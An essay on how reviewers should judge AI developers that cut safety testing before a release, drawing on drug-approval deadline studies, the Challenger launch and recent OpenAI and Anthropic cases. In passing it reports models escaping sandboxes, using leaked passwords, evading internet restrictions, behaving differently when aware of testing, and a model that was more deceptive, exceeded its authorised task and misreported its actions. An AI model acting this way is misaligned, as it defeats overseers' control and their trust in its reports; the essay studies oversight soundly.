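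Researchers can partly measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal signals that it was in a test. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, while most other results barely changed. This suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but still had some value. The effect may differ in size in later models, so a reviewer should ask for the same measurement on the model under review.

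Extra time can help with both problems if testers use it to improve the test. For Opus 5, Anthropic built some of its behavioural tests from real company code and working sessions so that they would look less like tests. A developer that stops early loses the chance to make these improvements, and a reviewer who only counts test runs will not notice that they are missing.

### Sorting the cuts

Once the reviewer knows what the completed tests can show, each cut can go into one of three groups.

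| Effect of the cut | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Less precision | The developer ran a fair sample of the same test | 60 automated runs instead of 300 |
| A danger left unexamined | No other test covers the same question | The human trial moved to day 90 |
| Nothing lost | The test was saturated, or another test had already answered the question | A cyber test on which the best models all score near the maximum |

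The first group is the easiest to handle, because the reviewer can state the loss as a number. In the example release, it is the difference between an upper bound of 4.9% and one of 1.0%. But this holds only if the missing runs would have tested the same things as the completed ones. If the last 100 runs were the only ones that covered a particular stage of making a weapon, the developer left that stage unexamined, and the cut belongs in the second group.

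The human trial belongs there too, because a model that fails at a task on its own may still be good at teaching people to do it. An upper bound on the model's own performance in the automated runs can't rule that out.

OpenAI faced a similar criticism in 2025. It had committed to retraining models on specially collected data to test whether they could be misused, for example to make biological weapons. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after such retraining, but gave no results for newer models. Ordinary tests of the newer models, however many, could not show what those models could do after retraining.

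Developers will prefer to put their cuts in the third group, and sometimes they are right. For example, Anthropic dropped the CyberGym cyber test from its Opus 5 testing because the best models had reached or nearly reached the maximum score.

Even so, when models saturate a test, a developer can lose a way to rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic used to run a set of AI research tasks for this purpose, because a model that failed them probably could not speed up research much. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic accepted that the set was no longer evidence that the model fell short of the danger threshold, and relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. Dropping those tasks loses nothing, but a reviewer should ask what now provides the evidence they used to provide. High scores can also be misleading. Amin Karbasi, a Cisco scientist,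 told Axios that when every model scores 95%, the developers may be training on the test.

Claims that one test duplicates another need checking separately for each danger. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without the usual test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. METR did test the model, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model fell well short of replacing human researchers. But METR's tests would not duplicate the kind of cyberattack exercises the UK institute had run on Opus 5. One government tester also cannot automatically replace another. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that the UK institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The UK institute did test the next model, Mythos 5.2, before release,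 but that test cannot show what it would have found in Mythos 5.1.

A true duplicate of an omitted test should cover the same danger on the same version of the model, with elicitation at least as good. If the reviewer cannot confirm all three, the omitted test still counts as missing.

### When an earlier model's results can stand in

Developers often skip a test because they have already run it on a similar model. Anthropic's policy allows it to leave out demanding work such as human trials for models that do not advance the frontier of ability, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. For Opus 5, it ran no human trials or sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. It relied on automated tests and its earlier assessment of Mythos 5, which it considered stronger. It also said that Claude Opus 4.8, in May 2026, and Claude Sonnet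 5, in June, did not advance the frontier of its models' abilities.

The reasoning is sound if the earlier model really was below the danger threshold and the new model is no more capable in the area that matters.

For Opus 5, the second point was hard to establish. It matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many of the automated biology tests, scoring 0.59 against 0.56, for example, on virology questions that include images. Anthropic ranked it lower mainly because of how it handled long, open-ended work. In one experiment, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

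This is useful evidence, and it shows that short automated tests can overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them. But it comes from three runs in total, with an unfinished version of Opus 5. A user who found a way to stop the endless checking might get much better results. Anthropic disclosed these details and did not claim to have run the experiments at scale, but a reviewer could reasonably want more evidence before accepting that the human trials were unnecessary.

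The first point, that the earlier finding still holds, can also turn out to be false. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 5 acting against its developer's wishes as very low, partly by comparison with Fable 5. By September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its general rating from very low to low because its models had misbehaved during cyber tests. When a developer revises an old finding, every later finding that depends on it needs rechecking.

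A judgment that relies on comparison with an earlier model also carries over the uncertainty of the earlier judgment, plus any that the comparison adds. In that September document, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supported the same judgment about the new model partly by noting that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1.

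Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large cumulative change. If each model is 5% better than the last on some measure, ten releases add up to a 63% improvement. Mowshowitz worries that if each model's risk is described as a small change from the previous one's, old arguments will stay in use after they have stopped being convincing. A safer rule is to compare the new model with the last one that went through the full tests. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period with a rule of this kind. A new waiting period would begin when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait.

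Results about ability generally carry over between similar models better than results about behaviour. A slightly weaker model will probably fail most of the tasks that a stronger one failed, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes with scale among the limits of its assessment. Behaviour can change sharply even between similar models, because developers adjust it in the later stages of training. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and counted how often they used passwords or files left outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, so a reviewer who used one model's result for the next would have greatly overestimated the rate each time. Changes can also be mixed. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological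 weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance. A developer should therefore repeat its tests of behaviour and safeguards for each model, even if it reuses results about ability.

The same caution applies to testing an unfinished version of a model. A former OpenAI employee criticised the company for testing versions that it was still developing, while OpenAI maintained that they were nearly identical to the final ones. Sometimes the difference makes the test stricter. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so a reassuring result for the early version would have been even stronger evidence about the released one. In either case, the developer can resolve much of the doubt by rerunning a small part of the test on the final version.

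Suppose the example developer had put its previous model through all 300 runs and the human trial, and found nothing worrying. The new model could still be several times better at the task, even though it also failed every run, because its 60 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 4.9%, compared with up to 1.0% for the old model. The developer therefore could not use these results to show that the two are about equally capable. To compare them, it would need related tasks on which both models sometimes succeed, run with the same tools and effort. If the new model did no better on those, the old human trial would be reasonable evidence about the new model. If it did clearly better, the developer could not use the old trial in place of the one it postponed.

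## Finding out whether the deadline drove the decision

The example developer may have stopped testing because of its rival's launch or because more runs would have taught it little. The same evidence is missing either way, but the reason affects how far a reviewer can trust the developer on points that outsiders can't easily check, such as whether the test tasks were realistic.

Nearly every release has a target date and a competitor, so pressure alone is weak evidence that the deadline drove the decision. The reviewer has to ask whether the developer would have made the same cut if the launch had been two months away. The reviewer can also check whether the developer cut the least informative tests, as it would if it thought some were worthless, or the slowest, as it would if it were short of time. The example developer put off the human trial, which was slow but had no substitute. It still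 planned to run the trial after release, so it can't easily argue that the trial wasn't worth running.

Five other signs can point to a deadline, although each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed the date before testing | Launch invitations, marketing plans | The date was provisional |
| The developer moved the pass mark after seeing results | Earlier versions of the framework and test plan | The old mark contained a mistake |
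| Staff had to prove danger, when normally they had to prove safety | Meeting notes, decision memo | Earlier tests had already made a strong case for safety |
| Objections never reached the person who approved the release | Distribution lists, drafts of the memo | The objection concerned a different decision |
| Exceptions became routine | Records of several past releases | The rule was too strict and due for revision |

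The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more common it is in deadline-driven cuts than in reasoned ones. Suppose a reviewer starts by thinking the two equally likely. If developers set the launch date early in 90% of deadline-driven cuts and 60% of reasoned ones, finding an early date raises the probability that the deadline drove the cut from 50% to only 60%. If they change the pass mark after seeing results in 30% of deadline-driven cuts and 3% of reasoned ones, finding such a change raises the probability from 50% to 91%. These rates are invented, but an early launch date is probably much weaker evidence than a late change to the pass mark.

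### Deadlines and drug safety

Researchers have studied the effect of deadlines on drug approvals for much longer than they have studied deadlines in AI. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return aimed to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later cut to 10, for most others.

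Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before the deadlines existed, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

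They then took 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. Their statistical model adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The ranges in this table follow from their published standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95% range |
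|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on a drug's label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a particular dosage form, for any reason | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The range for safety withdrawals is very wide because they are rare, so the ratio of 6.92 is much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Safety alerts were also significantly more common for drugs approved just before a deadline.

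Carpenter had already published a simpler comparison with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008, and the FDA found errors in it. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a black-box warning or a withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the relative risk from nearly five to three (an odds ratio of about 3.4).

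In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study. After correcting the data and adding variables, the three found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Confounding is a serious objection, because a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review, reach the deadline for that reason, and cause harm later even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by matching drugs approved near a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times, but acknowledged that they could not eliminate it.

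HealthDay summarises a later study that also found a link. Among drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than others, perhaps because they were the easy cases. Fast work is therefore not necessarily rushed, and a reviewer should not condemn a test just because it was short.

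*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) studied dates with no legal force. Drug approvals around the world surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. These dates are closer to an AI developer's launch date, which the developer usually sets itself. Confounding is also somewhat less likely, since there is no obvious reason for the riskiest drugs to be ready just before a holiday.

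The evidence suggests that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happened at the end of the process. In 2003 FDA staff had told government inspectors that they were rushing to finalise drug labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. The final steps in AI testing include reading transcripts and asking specialists about odd results, so a reviewer should check how long these took.

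The comparison with AI has limits. The FDA was judging trials that drug companies had already completed, whereas the example developer stopped its tests early and so had less evidence. The FDA also had no product to sell. These differences suggest that deadlines could do more damage in AI, but a developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a regulator can recall a drug from pharmacies.

### The launch date and the pass mark

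OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and that, before the tests began, it had already invited staff to a launch party. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests but that the company was rethinking its approach. Plaintiffs have since cited the rushed testing in lawsuits against OpenAI.

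The party invitation shows that OpenAI expected to launch, but it could still have delayed the release. It would be more useful to know whether anyone had written down, before testing, which results would cause a delay. If nobody had, staff with a bad result would have had to argue for a delay in the last week before a launch that their colleagues were already celebrating.

A developer can also meet its deadline by loosening the pass mark. Suppose the example developer's framework required evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the model succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts. After 60 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 4.9%, so it would not qualify. If the developer then raised the limit to 5%, the model would qualify without another test. If the developer had completed all 300 runs and the model had failed every one, the upper bound would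 have been 1.0%, which meets the original limit.

Some late changes are justified, for example when staff discover that a scoring program has been marking correct answers as wrong. The reviewer should ask whether the developer would have made the change if it had made the model look more dangerous. The reviewer should also check whether the developer looked for errors in both directions. Anthropic did not do this when it followed up its staff survey on Opus 4.6.

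It can be hard to tell whether a company has changed a rule or only explained it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that, as a precaution, OpenAI added safety training and automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities.

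The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said this was not enough. OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against a High model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release. It also alleged a breach of California law.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified in the safety report published with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

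If OpenAI's staff had read the framework the way the clarification describes before they knew how well the model would do, the fault lay in the drafting. If they settled on that reading only after realising that the model might be High, they effectively changed the standard it had to meet. Dated drafts and messages could show which happened, but the public documents don't.

A reviewer should also ask why OpenAI was more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either, the same caution would have required the extra safeguards. OpenAI would need better evidence on autonomy than on cybersecurity to justify treating them differently.

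A similar argument arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the incident appeared to meet the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, the level that restricts further development. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. A threshold has no effect until someone at the company decides a model has crossed it, so the reviewer should find out when staff first raised the possibility and how long the decision took.

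### Having to prove danger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (about 12 degrees Celsius).

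NASA had already delayed the flight several times. Its officials called the engineers' data inconclusive, according to the engineering magazine Create. A senior manager at Thiokol then told Robert Lund, its vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its recommendation against launching, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that engineers usually had to show in a preflight review that it was safe to launch. This time, he said, they had to prove that it was unsafe, and they couldn't.

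When the data are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines the outcome. The engineers had some evidence that cold made the seals less reliable, but too little to show that they would fail. That evidence was a good reason to wait if NASA required proof that launching was safe, but not if it required proof that launching was dangerous.

The example developer's 60 failed runs are inconclusive in the same way. If the testing team has to show that the model's success rate is below 2%, there are too few runs. If the team has to show that the rate is above 2% before anyone will delay the release, the runs can't show this because the model never succeeded. Fewer runs make it harder to prove either safety or danger, so a developer that has reversed the burden of proof benefits from testing less. The reviewer should check the meeting notes for who was asked to prove what, and compare this with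 the framework.

The NASA officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected after their managers gave way. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. According to the Online Ethics Center, Al McDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, learned only at the launch that a NASA official had not passed the engineers' concerns on to his NASA colleagues.

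Overruling an objection is different from bypassing it. A decision-maker who reads an objection and gives reasons for rejecting it has done their job, even if they turn out to be wrong. In the example release, the reviewer should compare the testing team's last message with the memo the approver received. If the team asked for more time and the memo leaves this out, the approver could not have weighed the request.

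The O-ring problem had also become familiar. Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings, and in 1985 NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the damage. The Presidential Commission found that the manager responsible waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how people at NASA came to accept damage they had once considered abnormal. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the Commission concluded that managers at the centre and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's explanation depends less than the Commission's on managers being at fault. A reviewer who looks only for people knowingly taking a forbidden risk could miss a team that always followed its own procedures for granting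 exceptions.

One postponed trial is weak evidence of whether the deadline drove the decision, so the reviewer needs records from earlier releases. If the example developer also postponed the human trials of its last four models, the rival's launch probably didn't cause the fifth postponement. The reviewer should check how many of those earlier trials eventually took place.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

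Some frameworks explicitly allow for competition. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

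Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under a new policy, adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careless company already offers a dangerous ability, withholding it elsewhere may prevent little harm. A careful developer that stops alone could lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals, and lose its influence over future rules. Publishing an exception in advance is also more honest than making an absolute promise and breaking it under pressure.

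The argument about harm is strongest for misuse, because someone refused by one model can turn to another. It is weaker if the model itself might act against its operators' wishes, since each new model adds a separate chance of that. Suppose five developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added only about two percentage points.

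These clauses could also weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the least careful company still sets that limit. Anthropic's exception depends on its position in the race. In a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut tests, nobody has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause.

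The example developer could use a clause like OpenAI's only if it showed that the model its rival launched had comparable dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, which would probably require testing that model too. It would also have to judge how much its own release added to the overall risk, and it had just postponed the trial that would have helped it do so. A reviewer should ask whether the developer invoked the clause at the time and met its conditions, or mentioned it only afterwards.

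### When OpenAI shelved a release

There is also evidence that test results can override a launch date. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

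OpenAI gave up something of commercial value, at an awkward time, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and that the cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

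This is evidence against assuming that OpenAI always puts its launch dates first. But OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful that month. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused some work on its most capable models after another model got around restrictions on internet access during training. Releasing a model that had failed its safety tests could have badly damaged the company's reputation. The public account of the decision also comes largely from OpenAI.

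The case also shows only how OpenAI responded to bad results it already had. The tests gave the company a reason to stop, and it might not have had one if staff had run fewer. A reviewer should therefore credit OpenAI for acting on these results, but should not assume it would be as careful about running a test whose result it didn't yet know.

### Judging the decision apart from its outcome

A developer can make the right decision for a bad reason. The example developer may have stopped testing only to match its rival, but the remaining 240 runs might still have found nothing. Even on the corrected 2008 figures, 85% of the drugs approved near a deadline had no black-box warning or safety withdrawal during the study. Pressure makes a mistake more likely, but it does not show that a particular decision was wrong.

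A good outcome also does not show that the decision was sound. The space shuttle programme completed 24 flights before Challenger was lost on the 25th. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely, so those flights did not prove that the shuttle was safe.

The reviewer should therefore assess separately how the developer reached its decision and whether the evidence available on day 10 supported it. Proof that the deadline drove the cut would be a reason to give less weight to the developer's unsupported opinions, such as a claim that novices would find the model's advice hard to follow. It would not change the upper bound of 4.9% from the 60 runs, provided the log is accurate and the runs were a fair sample.

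## Choosing how strict the review should be

Two reviewers can agree on everything that happened in the example release and still disagree about whether the developer acted acceptably, because one may ask only whether it broke a promise while the other asks whether it should have waited. The law sometimes determines which standard a regulator or court must apply. Auditors and independent evaluators usually have to choose a standard, and they should say which one they chose.

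### Four standards

From the most lenient to the strictest, a reviewer can ask about:

- Own rules: did the developer do what its safety framework and other commitments required?
- Sound process: did the right person decide, with the relevant facts and objections to hand, and give reasons?
- Reasonable decision: could a careful developer have decided this on the evidence it had?
- Fresh judgment: would the reviewer have made the same decision?

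To apply these to the example release, suppose the developer promises in its framework to do biological testing before release, but sets no number of runs and does not mention human trials. According to the decision memo, staff completed 60 of 300 runs and postponed the trial. The memo includes the testing team's request for more time and two reasons for refusing it: no run succeeded, and the company can withdraw a hosted model. Anyone can sign up for the service.

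The developer passes if judged by its own rules, because it promised some testing and did some, and a test plan is normally an intention that staff may revise. But this standard is only as demanding as the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 frameworks it assessed use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Even firmer wording can be disputed, as it was in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must also justify the framework, by explaining why a developer that follows it will avoid unacceptable risk.

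The developer also passes a review of its process, because the approver knew what was missing and answered the objection. If the memo had left out the testing team's request, the developer would have failed. A reviewer needs little technical knowledge to check this, but a company can document a bad decision well. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% for explaining how the company makes its go/no-go decisions. Seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that advises its leaders, but the leaders can decide without it. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the objection could realistically have changed the outcome.

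The decision itself was not reasonable. Neither of the developer's reasons addresses whether novices would get further with the model's help, and the developer could have limited the service to a small group of vetted customers until it found out.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues for comparing a developer with a prudent expert in the same field. What other developers usually do helps show what such an expert would do, but the whole industry may be careless. In the 1932 American case *The T.J. Hooper*, barges sank in a storm because their tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tug owners liable, although few tugs carried radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that American negligence law relies heavily on industry standards and practice, and that AI developers' failure to meet accepted standards may itself be a breach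 of their duty of care.

A reviewer using fresh judgment also needs to decide how much risk is acceptable. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues use a limit of a one-in-ten-million chance per year that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Testing alone could not show that a system meets this limit, because even if each test run could stand for a year of use, staff would need about 30 million runs in a row without such an event. Developers' frameworks offer little help. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give a probability it would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria among the field's unsolved problems. Two reviewers using fresh judgment might therefore disagree only because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

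Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| Facts | Own rules | Sound process | Reasonable decision | Fresh judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo omits the request for more time; anyone can sign up | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Memo includes the request; anyone can sign up | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Memo includes the request; only vetted customers until the trial is complete | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the reviewer would have waited |

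A developer can also fail a lenient standard and pass a stricter one. If the framework had required all 300 runs, the developer in the last row would have broken its own rules but still made a reasonable decision. A reviewer should report both findings, because a company that breaks its rules whenever it thinks best has not really committed to them.

### What should make a reviewer stricter

Checking the developer's rules and process takes little effort, so a reviewer should always do it. It is harder to decide whether to review the merits of the decision as well.

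The main reasons for a strict review are the severity of the possible harm and how far it reaches. If a failed test means that a chatbot gives dull answers, the developer can apply its own standards. But if it means that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, people who have never used the model could die. Those people can't protect themselves by choosing another product, and nobody asked them whether 60 runs were enough. The criticality rating described earlier helps reviewers judge how serious the possible harm is, but it leaves out who bears the risk and who profits from taking it.

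A reviewer has a reason to be lenient when the developer can withdraw its model, because the developer can then correct some mistakes. If the example developer had published the weights, the reviewer would have good reason to move to fresh judgment, because a reasonable decision could still be wrong and its effects permanent.

A reviewer should defer to a developer's expertise only on points that require it, and should defer less on points where one answer would save the developer money. An incomplete record is harder to handle, because it gives the reviewer less reason to trust the developer but also less evidence for a fresh judgment. The rule for refused documents applies here too, so the reviewer should treat whatever the missing material would have shown as unproven.

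For the example release, these factors favor the reasonable-decision standard. The possible harm is severe and would fall on outsiders, and the developer had money at stake, but the developer can still withdraw the model. A reviewer would need unusual expertise and some public authority to go further and insist on its own view of the right delay.

### Arguments about deference

Developers know their models better than outsiders do. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts that they may be the first able to measure some catastrophic risks, but argues that being the first line of defence does not entitle them to the final say. The paper is mainly about who controls what AI does inside a business that uses it. The same distinction applies to releases, because knowing how often a model fails a task does not make a company better at judging how much danger other people should accept.

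Developers also need to act quickly. That is a good argument against making them wait months for approval, but a weak one against a strict review after release, because such a review doesn't delay the release. Fear of a harsh review might make a developer slower next time, but in the example release, moving more slowly would have been better.

The lack of a settled science of testing is a better reason for restraint. Buhl and colleagues describe the methods for AI safety cases as being at an early stage, and note that critics of safety cases in other industries think such cases can give false assurance. If specialists disagree about which tests are informative, a reviewer should not fail a developer for choosing one respectable method over another. But a developer that is unsure how well its tests work has a reason to leave a larger margin for error, so this argument does not support running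 fewer tests. Some points are also settled, such as that 60 failures are weaker evidence than 300.

However, a developer may profit from a risk whose harm would fall mostly on others. Suppose an early release earns $50 million but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, but a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. The release makes financial sense for the company even though it leaves everyone else worse off on average.

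A developer's self-interest does not prove that its decision was wrong, and developers have plenty to lose from a disaster. OpenAI gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay can also hurt people outside the company who would have found the model useful. These are reasons not to presume bad faith, but they don't make a developer a suitable judge of how to weigh its own gains against other people's safety.

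A reviewer should therefore defer on technical choices that the developer has explained, but not on how much risk the public should bear.

### Avoiding hindsight

If the delayed trial takes place on day 90 and shows that novices get much further with the model's help, reviewers will find it hard to believe that the developer could not have predicted the result.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski tested how much knowing the outcome affects such judgments. Participants considered whether a city should pay for bridge tenders during the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group read the evidence as if at a hearing before the winter, and others read it as jurors after a flood. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group thought the city should hire the tenders, while 56.9% of the jurors thought it should have. Giving some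 of the jurors instructions designed to counter the effect made no significant difference.

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which even professional judges were more likely to find negligence when they knew about the harm, because they thought they would have foreseen it.

So telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't be enough. It would be better to give the record as it stood on day 10 to someone who doesn't know what happened next. If the review starts before the trial, the reviewers can write down their verdict before the results arrive.

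An outcome can still be useful evidence. *HINDSIGHT EVIDENCE* criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome reveals about the original risk. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If a disaster then happens, the higher figure becomes 100 times as likely as the lower one. But the disaster does not show that the developer could have known on day 10 that the higher figure was more likely. The reviewer can use the disaster as a reason to search the old record for warnings, but the warnings must actually be in that record.

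The fairest rule is to judge a developer by what it knew or could have found out with little time and money compared with the possible harm. Reading transcripts already on the company's computers clearly qualifies. Counting only what the developer knew would reward the company that tested least, while counting everything it could possibly have learned would make every harmful release unreasonable, since enough testing might have revealed almost anything.

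The example developer could not have learned the result of a full human trial cheaply. But it knew on day 10 that it had not answered the question the trial was meant to address, and a reviewer can fault it for that whatever the trial finds.

### When evidence is missing

The developer should have to show that its evidence was good enough for the release it chose. It decided which tests to run and it keeps the records, so it can usually produce the evidence more easily than anyone else. If others had to show that the evidence was not good enough, the developer would benefit from testing less, as the Challenger comparison showed.

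The developer does not have to prove that a model is completely safe, which nobody can do. For a hosted service limited to vetted customers, it might be enough to show that the model did badly on realistic tasks and that the safeguards held. If the weights are published, evidence about safeguards would count for little, because users can remove them.

A California Assembly analysis of AI legislation quotes a warning that acting on limited evidence may lead to unnecessary measures, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Putting the burden on developers will therefore sometimes delay a harmless model. That is usually a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one, but the difference shrinks when the possible harm is minor or easy to reverse.

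The reason the evidence is missing also matters. If the developer never ran a test, the question it was meant to answer stays open, just as it does when the developer refuses to hand over a document. If the developer ran the test but deleted the results, the reviewer may infer that they were bad, but should first rule out an innocent explanation, such as a routine deletion policy that the company followed before anyone had reason to object. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends something similar for lawsuits over AI agents, where missing or self-serving logs could count against whoever controlled the logging or shift the burden of proof to them.

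Sometimes no method yet exists for producing the evidence. The developer is not at fault for this, but it still has to justify releasing the model without that evidence.

A reviewer who accuses the developer of misconduct should bear the burden of proof. A missing test log may leave the model's safety unproven, but it does not prove that anyone lied. A reviewer who alleges that staff falsified the count of 60 runs, for example, should have to produce evidence of it.

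### Urgency of the developer's own making

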